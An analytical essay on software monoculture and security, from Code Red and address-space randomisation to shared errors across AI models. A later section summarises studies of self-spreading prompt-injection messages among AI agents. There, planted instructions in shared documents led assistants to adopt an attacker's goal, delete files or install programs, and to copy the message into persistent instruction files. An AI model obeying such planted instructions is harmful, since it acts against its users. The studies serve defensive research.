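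Marc Jegers and Leo Van Hove objected in 2020 that Arce had misread Metcalfe's law. Under that law, a network's value grows with the square of its number of users, so its value to each user grows in proportion to that number. With 90% of users on one platform, Arce's measure makes the large network worth 81 times as much to each user as the small one, instead of the nine times implied by Metcalfe's law.

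Correcting this changes how many attacks users will tolerate, but not the square root, which depends only on the attackers' gains. In the example with 55% and 50%, the first platform would attract 57% of attackers instead of 61%, and its relative risk would be about 1.1. The largest share the model allows would rise from 59% to 62%, still far below Windows' share.

### Can attackers prevent a monopoly?

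Biologists credit parasites with maintaining variety among their hosts. Two other models suggest that attackers can also maintain variety in software, where the advantage of a large network would otherwise let one platform take the whole market.

In a 2014 model by Alfredo Garcia, Yue Sun and Joseph Shen, which Arce summarises in his 2026 paper, two platforms set their prices and security over time, and attackers prefer the platform with more users. If that preference is weak, attackers target both platforms fairly evenly, and the leader can stay ahead by spending more on security. If it is strong, security becomes expensive for the leader, the smaller platform competes with lower prices and better security, and the two move towards equal market shares.

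Attacks shrink the dominant platform more in this model than in the others, but Garcia and his co-authors assume that attackers prefer that platform. They derive how strong the preference must be to even out the market. The platforms end up with equal shares rather than taking turns to lead.

Sen, Verma and Heim (2020), in *Impact of Cyberattacks by Malicious Hackers on the Competition in Software Markets*, compared a market without attacks to one where attackers target one platform and one where they target both. Attackers made monopoly less likely and competition more likely. But under some conditions, a less secure platform that attackers targeted could drive its safer rival out of the market. This exception is a reason for caution about comparing attackers to parasites, because a parasite that infected only one type of host would hardly ever help that type take over. This model, too,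 assumes the pattern of attacks and their chance of success.

None of these models, as described, accounts for the work of moving to another platform, so leaving is easier in them than it was for IIS owners. They may also exaggerate the harm, since most sites that Code Red hit could go on serving pages once their owners had cleaned them. Arce's 2026 paper considers a version in which users keep part of a platform's benefit after a successful attack. The more they keep, the less reason attacks give them to leave.

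### When better defences attract attackers

In the 2026 paper, each platform also chooses how intensively to monitor for attacks, and monitoring has a cost. In the basic version of the model, monitoring catches every attack it covers, and an attacker who is caught loses as much as he hoped to gain.

Arce finds that stronger defences have two opposite effects on attacks. They discourage attackers directly, but they also attract users, which makes the platform a better target. He derives the direction of each effect but not which is larger, so he shows only that better defences could increase attacks.

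According to the abstract, targeting rises with market share "regardless of an ecosystem's defenses" (an ecosystem is a platform with its users). This doesn't follow from the model. Suppose each platform is worth 100 to an attacker, an attack costs him 10 and both platforms have equal defences. By Arce's formula, a larger share then attracts attackers only if the defences catch fewer than 45% of attacks. Above that level, the average attack loses money and a larger share makes a platform less attractive. Real attackers would presumably give up, but those in the model have to attack one platform or the other. The claim is therefore reasonable for attacks that are still profitable.

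Arce relies on other people's data for the direction of the effect, and writes that he could find no evidence to the contrary. But most of the studies he cites concern large firms, which can attract attackers whatever software they run. Only one deals with platforms, a follow-up to Vasek and Moore's work on hacked websites, where the effect of market share was small.

He also concludes that when one platform strengthens its defences, its rival will do the same. His calculation shows how much the rival would have to improve to keep its users, but not whether the improvement would be worth the money, which depends on what the vendor stands to lose.

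### Do vendors with fewer rivals patch faster?

If dominance made a vendor lazy, attacks might eventually drive its users away. *CyberInsecurity*, the 2003 report on Microsoft's monopoly, warned about a dominant vendor's incentives. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, tested the idea on web browsers. Browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality instead of price.

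Jo began with a model in which users who are willing to switch divide themselves according to how secure each browser is. If there are *n* vendors and a fraction *B* of users never switch, the security each vendor provides is proportional to

√[(1 − *B*)(*n* − 1)] / *n*.

In this model, a monopolist provides no security, because better security brings it no new users. Vendors provide the most when there are two of them. With eight, each provides about a third less, because each has less to gain from an improvement. Loyal users also weaken the incentive. If three-quarters of users would never leave, security is half what it would be if everyone were willing to switch. By this reasoning, the habits that kept owners on IIS would also have reduced Microsoft's incentive to make it safer.

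The data covered 586 browser flaws that vendors patched between 2007 and 2016, about three-quarters of them in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Three research programmes had reported the flaws privately to the vendors and recorded the dates, so Jo could measure how long each patch took. The average was 100 days. She compared these times with the number of browsers that had more than 0.5% of the market, which ranged from four to eight. She controlled for the type and severity of the flaw, the age of the software, the vendor and the general trend over time.

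Patches arrived about five days sooner when a vendor had one fewer rival. A second measure of concentration, based on the sizes of the vendors' shares, was also associated with faster patching. This is evidence against the view that competition always improves security, although five days out of 100 is a small difference.

In one of Jo's two statistical models, losing a rival shortened patching time by about 7% for most vendors but lengthened it by about 21% for a dominant vendor, defined as one with at least 40% of the market. With a cut-off of 50%, the increase was about 59%. In the other model, an ordinary linear regression, dominance had no statistically significant effect.

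Jo also concludes that, for a given number of rivals, a dominant vendor is slower. Her estimates support this only when rivals are few. At the 40% cut-off, they imply that a dominant vendor takes about 60% longer than others in a market of five browsers, about the same time in a market of seven, and a quarter less time in a market of eight.

These estimates are less certain than a sample of 586 suggests. Flaws reported in the same quarter share the same market conditions, so ten years of data provide at most 40 different markets to compare, and neighbouring quarters are much alike. Only 13% of the flaws belonged to a vendor above the 40% cut-off. The study also left out flaws that nobody had patched, which would hide the worst cases of neglect.

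Vendors patched a flaw almost 50 days sooner when a disclosure programme published it on schedule instead of late, a much bigger difference than the one associated with the loss of a rival. But these programmes often publish a flaw once its patch is out, so fast patching may have caused much of the on-schedule disclosure.

The leading browser did change, from Internet Explorer, which was far ahead in 2007, to Google's Chrome, which had 53% of the market ten years later. Users may have left Internet Explorer partly because of its reputation for poor security, but Google had promoted Chrome as fast and simple as well as secure, and we can't tell from market shares alone which of these persuaded people to switch.

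## Randomised copies of the same software: Windows Vista and after

Since few owners change platform to escape attackers, engineers might instead make the copies of a dominant platform differ from one another. Sexual reproduction has a similar effect in living things. A clone passes all its genes to its offspring, so a parasite that infects the parent well will also infect the offspring well. Sexual reproduction shuffles the genes of two parents, which biologists call recombination. One explanation for why sex is so common is that it produces offspring the parents' parasites are not adapted to.

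*Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) proposed an equivalent for software. A programming language specifies what a program must do but leaves open many details of how the machine does it, such as where in memory each piece of data goes. Manufacturers usually made these details the same in every copy, although users didn't need them to be. The proposal was to vary them at random. A well-behaved program would run as before, but an exploit that relied on the details of one copy would fail on most others.

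They also argued that if randomisation forced attackers to tailor each attack to one particular machine, only sites with valuable information would be worth the effort. Software with a large installed share would then be much less attractive to attackers. This argument assumes that adapting an exploit to each machine continues to take a lot of work.

Their experiment tested a defence against the buffer overflow, then a very common kind of attack. A program sets aside some memory for input, and if it doesn't check the length, a long input overwrites whatever comes next. That can include the address of the code the program will run afterwards, so an attacker who knows how the memory is arranged can take control. Forrest and colleagues changed a compiler, the tool that turns a program's text into machine instructions, so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of random padding to the larger blocks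 of memory. The padding stopped a published attack on a Linux printing program and had a negligible effect on the speed of the two programs they timed.

The test covered only one attack on one program, and the padding could take only eight sizes. The method also required compiling a separate copy for each owner, whereas software companies send everyone the same file. The authors expected changes made when a program loads to be cheaper.

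### What Vista changed

With address-space layout randomisation, everyone receives the same files, but each machine loads programs and shared system code at unpredictable positions in memory. An exploit that relies on a fixed position will therefore usually fail.

OpenBSD and a security add-on for Linux already randomised the position of code in memory when Microsoft added this feature to a test version of Windows Vista in May 2006. *Six Facts about Address Space Layout Randomization on Windows* (Thompson, 2020) says that earlier versions of Windows were carefully designed to load system code at the same positions on every machine, which saved memory and a little time. These fixed positions also helped worm writers. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Address Space Layout Randomization*, give the example of Slammer, which used the same code on every server it infected.

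Microsoft's *Address Space Layout Randomization in Windows Vista* said that the system would choose among 256 positions each time the computer started, and warned that the feature was "not a panacea". The security researcher David Litchfield welcomed it the same month in *ASLR now built into Vista* (2006), writing that exploiting overflows remotely had become a lot harder.

Dan Geer, who had lost his job over the 2003 report on Microsoft's monopoly, called Vista's randomisation "real vindication for us" in eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*. He said the idea had gone from something that could get a person fired to a product plan at Microsoft. Vista's randomisation supports the report's view that identical copies are dangerous. But the report's goal was to make society less dependent on Windows, and Microsoft added variety without giving up any customers.

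Randomisation was also much cheaper for those customers than mixing platforms. Continental Airlines' security director told eWeek that the company considered diversifying after Slammer disrupted its operations, but found that it would need specialist staff for each system. Administrators can manage a thousand randomised copies of Windows as if they were identical.

### Code Red with 256 positions

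Code Red relied on one memory location that was the same on all its victims. If each server had instead used one of 256 positions, chosen at random, only one attempt in 256 would have succeeded. The worm's initial compromise rate, *K*, would have fallen from 1.8 per hour to 1.8 / 256, or about 0.007. The table applies the same division to the other two worms.

| Worm | *K* per hour, fixed positions | *K* per hour, 256 positions | Average time to infect one more machine, 256 positions |
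|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 1.8 | 0.007 | 6 days |
| Witty, peak rate | 9.8 | 0.04 | 26 hours |
| Slammer | 250 | 1.0 | 1 hour |

Owners could have stopped Code Red by cleaning infected machines within a few days. Slammer would still have spread dangerously, though more slowly than the real Code Red did. By comparison, the 2003 report's proposed 50% cap on any operating system would only have halved *K*.

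Randomisation has this effect because it divides one common platform into many rare ones. A worm that always tries the same position can infect only the machines that use it. Code Red could have infected about 1,400 of its 359,000 machines this way. In biological terms, each arrangement is a type with a share of 1/256, and machines change type when they restart.

The worm would still have harmed the other servers because, as Thompson explains, an exploit that uses the wrong position crashes the program instead of taking it over. It would have crashed about 255 servers for every one it infected. An owner who fears data theft would gladly accept that trade, but one who needs the servers to keep running would gain much less.

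### Guesses, leaks and flaws that need no position

Forrest and colleagues compared a random layout to an automatically generated secret that an attacker has to know but a properly working program does not need to know. A secret with only 256 possible values is weak if the attacker can keep guessing.

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) had already tested this on Linux in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*. They needed an average of 216 seconds to break into a randomised Apache server, and concluded that on 32-bit machines, the standard type at the time, randomisation's only benefit was to slow worms a little. Code Red took about 33 minutes to find each new victim, so if infected machines could keep scanning while they guessed the memory layout, an extra 216 seconds per victim would have raised its doubling time only from 23 minutes to about 25.

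That result is very different from a *K* of 0.007, mainly because of what happens after a wrong guess. The attacker gets only one attempt if the server stays down, but he can keep trying until he succeeds if it restarts with the same layout. Brad, a contributor to the Dailydave security mailing list, objected that the 216 seconds depended on Apache accepting 150 connections at once, which other server programs would not do. That is a reasonable objection to the exact time, but a slower attack could still succeed if nobody noticed the crashes.

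Microsoft could have used up to 32,768 positions for program files but chose 256. In *Alleged Bugs in Windows Vista’s ASLR Implementation*, Microsoft said that more positions would have broken up the memory available to programs. It also asked whether anyone whose browser crashed on a website would go back another 255 times. Probably nobody would, but that limits repeated guessing only against programs that a person has to reopen. A server may restart by itself, and an attacker can contact it whenever he likes.

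Newer 64-bit programs can be loaded at far more positions in memory than 32-bit ones. Thompson puts the number on Windows at between 2<sup>17</sup> and 2<sup>19</sup> (roughly 131,000 to 524,000). At ten guesses a second, an attacker would need less than a minute for a 32-bit program and a few hours for a 64-bit one, which gives defenders time to notice. Changing the layout more often helps much less than adding positions. Shacham and colleagues found that it at most doubles the attacker's work.

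Having more possible positions doesn't help if the program reveals which one it is using. Windows moves each program file as a single block, so one leaked address, perhaps in an error message, can reveal the position of everything else in the file. Many programs in Vista did not move at all. Microsoft's *Windows Vista Address Space Layout Randomization* says that programs from outside the operating system stayed at fixed positions unless their makers opted in.

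Some attacks don't depend on knowing where anything is in memory. In one of Thompson's examples, a long input overruns its space and overwrites the neighbouring data that records whether the user is an administrator. The two stay next to each other wherever the program loads, so the attack works on every copy. The Mirai malware needed only default passwords, which would also have worked on devices with randomised memory. CrowdStrike's faulty update disabled Windows machines even though modern Windows randomises its memory layout.

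Variety therefore protects machines only if it changes something the attack needs them to have in common. Thompson writes that attackers must now defeat randomisation to exploit virtually all modern flaws of the buffer-overflow kind. Attackers who do this have stayed on the common platform and improved their methods, which fits an arms race better than the Red Queen's cycle of common types.

A compiler can also produce versions of a program that differ in their instructions, which makes it harder for attackers to reuse pieces of the program's own code. *ROP Gadget Prevalence and Survival Under Compiler-based Binary Diversification Schemes* found that a small set of such versions was enough to eliminate 90% to 99% of the reusable pieces in a collection of real applications. But the few pieces that remained might still allow an attack, in which case the percentage greatly overstates the protection.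 Coffman and Gearhart (2019) also caution that it is difficult to measure reliably how well software diversity works.

Another approach doesn't rely on secrets. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues run several different versions of a program side by side, give them all the same input, and watch for differences in behaviour. An attacker has to compromise every version with one input, and learning how each is arranged doesn't help if no single input works on all of them. The drawback is that the machine does the same work several times.

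### How much different products share

Different products differ in far more than memory positions, but two products can still have the same flaw. *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) examined 2,270 flaws that a US government database listed for 11 server operating systems between 1994 and 2011. The counts for the individual systems add up to 3,168, so each flaw affected 1.4 of the 11 systems on average, and at least 60% must have affected just one.

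Eleven of the 55 pairs of systems had no flaw in common. The number rose to 21 when Garcia and colleagues left out flaws in optional applications and flaws that an attacker could not exploit over a network. Systems from the same family, such as Windows 2000 and Windows 2003, shared the most flaws. Linux distributions shared fewer flaws than the team had expected, because their makers customise the software.

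These figures suggest that a mixture of unrelated systems would stop most single exploits from working everywhere. They may understate the benefit, since a flaw that two systems share can require a different exploit for each. However, the database lists only reported flaws and does not record how many machines attackers compromised. Han, Gao and Deng (2009), in *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, also favoured mixing off-the-shelf products, after studying application flaws published in 2007.

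Mixing versions of one system is a weaker substitute. *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures* (Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues, 2019) studied six server systems from 2012 to 2017 and found that most new flaws in the older releases were also present in the latest ones. In the three Linux systems, about 40% of flaws were in the kernel, the core that all Linux distributions use in some version.

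This makes it hard to put a single number on diversity. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman (2018), in *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security*, borrowed a measure from ecology. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of type *i*, the effective number of types is

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>).

When all types are equally common, *D* is the number of types. For desktop systems in June 2013, when Windows had a 91.5% share, *D* was only 1.39, or 3.97 if each version is counted as a separate system. A measure of diversity is useful only for attacks that depend on the differences it counts. One version of Windows with 256 equally likely layouts would have a *D* of 256 against an exploit that needs a fixed position, but 1 against an attack that uses a stolen password.

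Separate teams can also write different versions of a program on purpose. However, an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, summarised by Garcia and colleagues, found that independently written versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. Such joint failures were still fairly rare, so the extra versions were useful. AI models could make writing many versions much cheaper, but if separate teams tend to make the same mistakes, versions from a single model may well share even more of them.

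### When a mixture makes things worse

A mixture of software can include bad products as well as good ones. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a working exploit for product A, and that one exploit takes over every machine that runs A. The table compares a network that uses only A with networks that run a second product on half of their machines. It assumes that the attacker tries both products and that his chances on each are independent.

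| Software on the network | Average share of machines lost | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Half A, half B (10% chance of an exploit) | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| Half A, half C (50% chance of an exploit) | 30% | 55% | 5% |

Adding B makes a total loss much less likely and leaves the average number of machines lost unchanged. Adding C halves the chance of a total loss but triples that average. An organisation that needs only a few machines to survive might accept C, while one that would suffer from any break-in should prefer A alone.

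Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, reached a similar conclusion with a far more detailed model. They represented a network as a graph of applications, library functions and operating-system functions, with links wherever one calls or communicates with another. They gave a simulated attacker a set of exploits and compared mixtures of software. Diversity did not always improve the whole network's security, because its effect depended heavily on how vulnerable the alternative products were.

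More variety helped against an attacker with a fixed set of exploits, as long as he could not exploit every flaw. Where it helped, varying several layers of software worked better than varying one. Assuming that different products have independent flaws, as the table above does, made the attacker's task look harder than it was. The most effective defences in the simulations were reducing the number of flaws or keeping exploits from attackers, and blocking every function call or communication not explicitly authorised.

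How different software is distributed across a network also matters. In *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks*, Zhang, Cho and colleagues (2020) simulated cutting links between machines with the same software and adding links between machines with different software. This contained infections better than keeping the links and reassigning the software. It addresses the weakness that Code Red II exploited by concentrating on nearby machines, but real organisations can't always choose which of their computers need to communicate.

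Chen, Cam and Xu's *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity* (2021) simulated networks that keep changing their software, much as recombination makes each generation differ from the last. Changing it on a schedule helped only when the changes were frequent and covered much of the network, which was expensive. Changing it in response to an attack worked better in most cases, but the defender first has to detect the attack. Chen, Cam and Xu warn that their findings depend on the settings they chose.

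## AI models and emulated minds run in many copies

Two computers running the same version of Windows now differ at least in how they arrange their memory, but every copy of an AI model has the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to an input. An input that misleads one copy therefore tends to mislead the others.

It won't always do so, because most language models choose their words partly at random, and copies work with different instructions and memories. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how alike the copies' mistakes are. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, answered 50 forecasting questions. When two agents ran the same model, the correlation between their errors averaged 0.68. If the errors of *N* agents have an average correlation of *ρ*, the group is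 worth

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

independent forecasters. Ten copies are then worth about 1.4, and no number of copies could be worth more than 1/0.68, or about 1.5. In a market of ten agents running one model, the group was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent working alone.

### Different brands, similar mistakes

Someone who wants more variety could use models from several companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much variety this provides in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on a second set of questions, it was 60%, compared with 33%.

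Random picking is a low standard for comparison, because some wrong answers are so tempting that two students who had never met would often choose the same one. Comparing different pairs of models is more informative. In the first set, two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. In the second set, that difference was only 2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average ones. A customer who buys from two leading companies may therefore get less variety than they expect. Some of this agreement could come from errors in the answer key, since good models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

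Models sold under different brands can also be closely related. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Variety between models still helps. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants for the same job. If all 20 had used one model and ranked the applicants identically, 75% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a model picked at random, about 20% got none. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job.

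Other measurements show that models share mistakes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems to four models, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. If the four made mistakes independently and equally often, each would have to be wrong 49% of the time to produce that many, about as often as if it were guessing.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. It suggests overlapping training data and similar human feedback training and designs as possible causes. These correlations are higher than the 0.68 for copies of one model, but the two can't be compared because *The Oracle's Fingerprint* defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Every model's error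 on a question therefore contains the same outcome, which raises the correlation. If two forecasters independently picked probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half of the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86.

Nathanael Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measurement of shared mistakes depends on how much agreement the researcher would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions are included. Hard questions make all models fail together, so the researcher has to decide how much of the agreement to attribute to the questions. There is good evidence that models from different companies share many mistakes, but there is no single figure for how many.

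### Whether attacks carry over

Shared mistakes don't prove that models share weaknesses an attacker can use. An attacker looks for unusual inputs that make a model fail, and two models with similar exam results could fail on different ones.

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied messages that persuade an AI agent to adopt a goal or perform an action and then pass the message on. They found effective messages through a kind of artificial evolution, where a language model wrote variations and the ones that spread best became the basis for the next round. Four of the messages asked for an action, ranging from leaving an advertisement in a file to deleting a user's files.

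They developed these four against Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The messages also usually worked on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. But they failed completely on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. The attack transferred more easily between companies than between models from the same company. Counting brands would overstate the variety among Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, and would not capture the difference between Haiku and Sonnet.

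Some results suggest that these messages, like many parasites, work only on certain hosts. GPT-5.4 accepted the messages that contained a request for action, but in another experiment it rejected a message about AI supremacy that spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet's resistance looks more general. Papadopoulos and colleagues couldn't develop even a harmless self-copying message that worked on it, because it treated any self-copying as a warning sign. A model that resists nearly all such messages would be a safe choice even if it became very common.

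None of these models was among the strongest by the end of 2026. The four messages show that an attack that works on one company's model can also work on another's, but they are too few to establish how often this happens.

### Outbreaks among identical assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, each with a personal AI assistant. The assistants couldn't communicate directly, but their users shared documents and asked the assistants to read and write them. An attacker planted instructions in one document. An assistant that saved these in its memory might copy them into documents it wrote later, and other assistants could then pick them up. In the main experiments, the attacker also ran an outside service that restored the instructions whenever an assistant sent it a document.

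Every assistant in a group used the same model and the same software around it, a popular program called OpenClaw.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Chance of adopting it after reading an affected document | Runs in which it passed through at least four assistants in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 76% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% | 61% |
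| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 76% |

Identical copies didn't all fail. Nearly a third of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna didn't adopt the goal even after reading an affected document. Many others never read one, because infected assistants often left the instructions out of what they wrote. The figures don't fairly rank the models' security, because the researchers developed a separate attack for each model and put much more work into some than others.

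The attack spread much more slowly than a worm. In three larger groups of 30 assistants, it reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants, but gained only about one every two time steps. A scanning worm speeds up as infected machines multiply, whereas these assistants had to wait until their users asked them to read something. People who notice such an outbreak should have more time to respond than the owners of machines infected by Witty or Slammer had.

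Wiping an assistant's memory isn't enough to end the outbreak, because the affected documents remain in circulation and can infect it again. In a group running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the group's 30 infections.

The attack was weaker without the outside service. In a test on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21% of assistants took in both the goal and the instructions for spreading it, and the attack reached a second assistant in 30% of runs. Companies that restrict which outside services their assistants can contact would therefore remove much, but not all, of the danger.

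### Would a mixture of models slow the spread?

These groups each ran a single model, so the experiments don't show what would happen in a group of different models. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that ideas would survive less easily in a more varied pool of agents.

In the large groups, each infected assistant infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others early in an outbreak. If half of the assistants had run a model on which the attack didn't work, that number would have been roughly halved, to between 0.65 and 1.05. In the standard epidemic model, an outbreak dies out when the number is below 1, so a mixture would have stopped most of these outbreaks early. This assumes that epidemic models apply to agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that an epidemic model could reproduce how a meaningless codeword spread among cooperating agents and the overall course of some simulated attacks. But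 an average curve is easy to fit, and other models might fit it too.

Which assistants run the other model could matter more than how many do. In the large groups, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of all infections. Each of the three biggest spreaders was the assistant whose documents were read by the most other assistants. A company could give a more resistant model to the few assistants that write widely shared reports and leave the rest as they are.

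An attacker could respond by planting instructions for both models in one document, as a worm can carry two exploits. If a single message works on both models, as some messages in *Mind Viruses* did, the attacker wouldn't need to do even that extra work to target a mixture.

Warnings might be an easier defence than a mixture of different agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph about self-spreading ideas to agents' standing instructions, and this almost completely stopped the spread. They tried to develop messages that would get past the warning, but failed. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message. The owner of a million identical agents could add such a paragraph to all of them at once.

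Superficial variety among the agents did much less than the warning to limit the attack. The messages spread even among agents with distinct characters, such as a pirate or a Zen master. One agent agreed, in pirate slang, to install the attacker's program. Unlike the warning, a change of character didn't affect anything the attack relied on.

### Whether attackers choose the most used model

An attack on an AI agent can depend on the software around the model as well as the model itself. In one experiment in *Mind Viruses*, agents could edit a file that the software added to their instructions at the start of every session. Agents that saved the message there passed it on in 55% of their meetings with other agents, compared with 17% for agents that saved it in an ordinary file. OpenClaw has an editable file of this kind, doesn't screen what an assistant writes to its memory, and lets it contact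 public websites by default. Attackers who rely on such features would care about OpenClaw's installed share and might not care which model its users chose.

Attackers have a reason to prefer common models if each attack needs a lot of preparation. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that developing an attack took between 109 and 4,002 test jobs, depending on the model, with GPT-5.6 Luna taking the most. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. Once they had a working attack, they could reuse it unchanged with new goals and in new groups. The same combination of heavy preparation and easy reuse favours attacks on common software. But the nearly 40-fold difference in preparation also gives attackers a reason to target weaker models.

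An attacker who writes in plain language also doesn't have to choose which model to target, since anyone can post a message on a public site and wait for agents to read it without knowing what model they run. *Share-Borne AI Virus* mentions a report that found 506 posts with planted instructions within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found several attempts to spread self-copying messages there, but no evidence that any was very successful. In their imitation of such a site, agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message.

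A count of posts can't show whether users of the most common model were at greater risk. Calculating relative risk would require the number of successful attacks on agents running each model and the number of agents running that model on the same site over the same period. Agents differ in how much they read and what they are allowed to do, so a rate per thousand documents read would be better than a rate per agent. The records would also have to identify the agent software, since a popular model might look dangerous only because people often ran it in a poorly secured tool.

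Decoys could separate attackers' preferences from the strength of the defences. Researchers could place decoy agents that differ only in their model on the same sites and see which attacks succeeded. They could then test each message they collected on all the models to find out which one attackers were targeting. If most messages worked best on the leading model, and newer messages worked best on its replacement when another model took the lead, that would be good evidence that attackers follow installed share. If the messages worked about equally well on all the models, attackers probably weren't choosing between them.

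### Theft and manipulation of emulated minds

A whole brain emulation would be a software copy of a person's mind, made by scanning the brain in detail and building a model that behaves like the original. Nobody has done this for a human brain, and philosophers disagree about whether it could work, so everything written about the security of such minds is theoretical.

Anders Sandberg, who has written on the ethics of emulation, warns that anyone with access to the computer an emulation runs on could erase it or change its mental states, and could copy it without its noticing (quoted in Chomanski 2022, *Sims and Vulnerability*). Chomanski compares the emulation to a very small child who depends on others to survive, except that it would have an adult's mind and might remain dependent for its entire existence.

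Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, link the danger of brain emulation to computer security in general. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their rights to computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. They also think that publishing the technology openly makes it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is unavoidable. They tentatively favour openness.

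In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a society of emulations, or "ems", in which employers train one em and copy it as many times as they need. Most ems fear the theft of their minds, which could lead to slavery, torture or the exposure of their secrets, though they have many ways to prevent theft. Hanson thinks slavery would bring little profit, because competition would push wages down close to the cost of the computers, which a thief would also have to pay. But if the thief could steal the computing time too, as Eckersley and Sandberg fear, he would keep the entire wage.

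Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects the incentive to pirate emulations to be greater than for any software today, because emulated workers would account for much more of a business's costs. The paper is mainly about groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, which he argues would be more productive than selfish individuals and could come to dominate an unregulated market.

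Owners could test copies thoroughly before relying on them. Shulman suggests psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. After a short period of work, owners would replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state, so its loyalties would have no time to change. A government could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with billions of copies of one trusted mind.

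Shulman treats this uniformity as a strength and doesn't discuss what would happen if all the copies shared a flaw. An argument, threat or deception that turned one police copy against its government would probably work on many others. Replacing the copies with fresh ones would remove the effects of the manipulation, but the fresh copies would have the same weakness and no memory of it being exploited.

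One of his proposals would reduce this danger, though he made it for another reason. He imagines two states that don't trust each other, each run by copies of a different mind. They enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams, whose members can each warn the outside world separately, so an attacker trying to hide a violation would have to corrupt the members from both states. Adding a second type of machine to an ordinary network can give an intruder another way in, but adding a different kind of mind to an inspection team is much more likely to help, because one honest member is enough to raise the alarm.

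Hanson doubts that copies would be as uniform as Shulman thinks. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, an Overcoming Bias post replying to the paper, he argued that a group that always returns to a single version will innovate less. Copies that learn different jobs may also have no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average could be worse at each job than a specialist.

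Hanson still forecasts a quite uniform population. He calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most wages. These clans would discriminate against less common ones, so being common would be an advantage, as it is for software that many people already use. If the 1,000 clans were equally large, however, each would have only 0.1% of the population, making it far less concentrated than the market for desktop computers.

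### Why a common mind could be at greater risk

An attacker could use a stolen copy to rehearse, even if he never put it to work. Suppose one approach in 1,000 would persuade a particular guard to open a door. An attacker who gets a single attempt has a 0.1% chance. If he has stolen a copy of the guard, he can try an approach, restore the copy to its saved state so that it doesn't remember the failure and become more suspicious, and try another. He has a 63% chance of finding an approach that works within 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance within 5,000.

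Shulman's loyalty tests would work just as well for an attacker with a stolen copy, who could also stage situations and inspect the software. Hanson expects emulated minds to agree to occasional tests in simulations they can't distinguish from reality, and to behave especially loyally in unusual situations in case they are being tested. The attacker could use the same kind of simulation to look for a manipulation that doesn't seem unusual to the emulated mind.

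The thief could use what he learned from one copy on every other copy of the same mind. A copy from a large clan would therefore be worth more to him than one from a small clan, which gives attackers a reason to prefer common minds.

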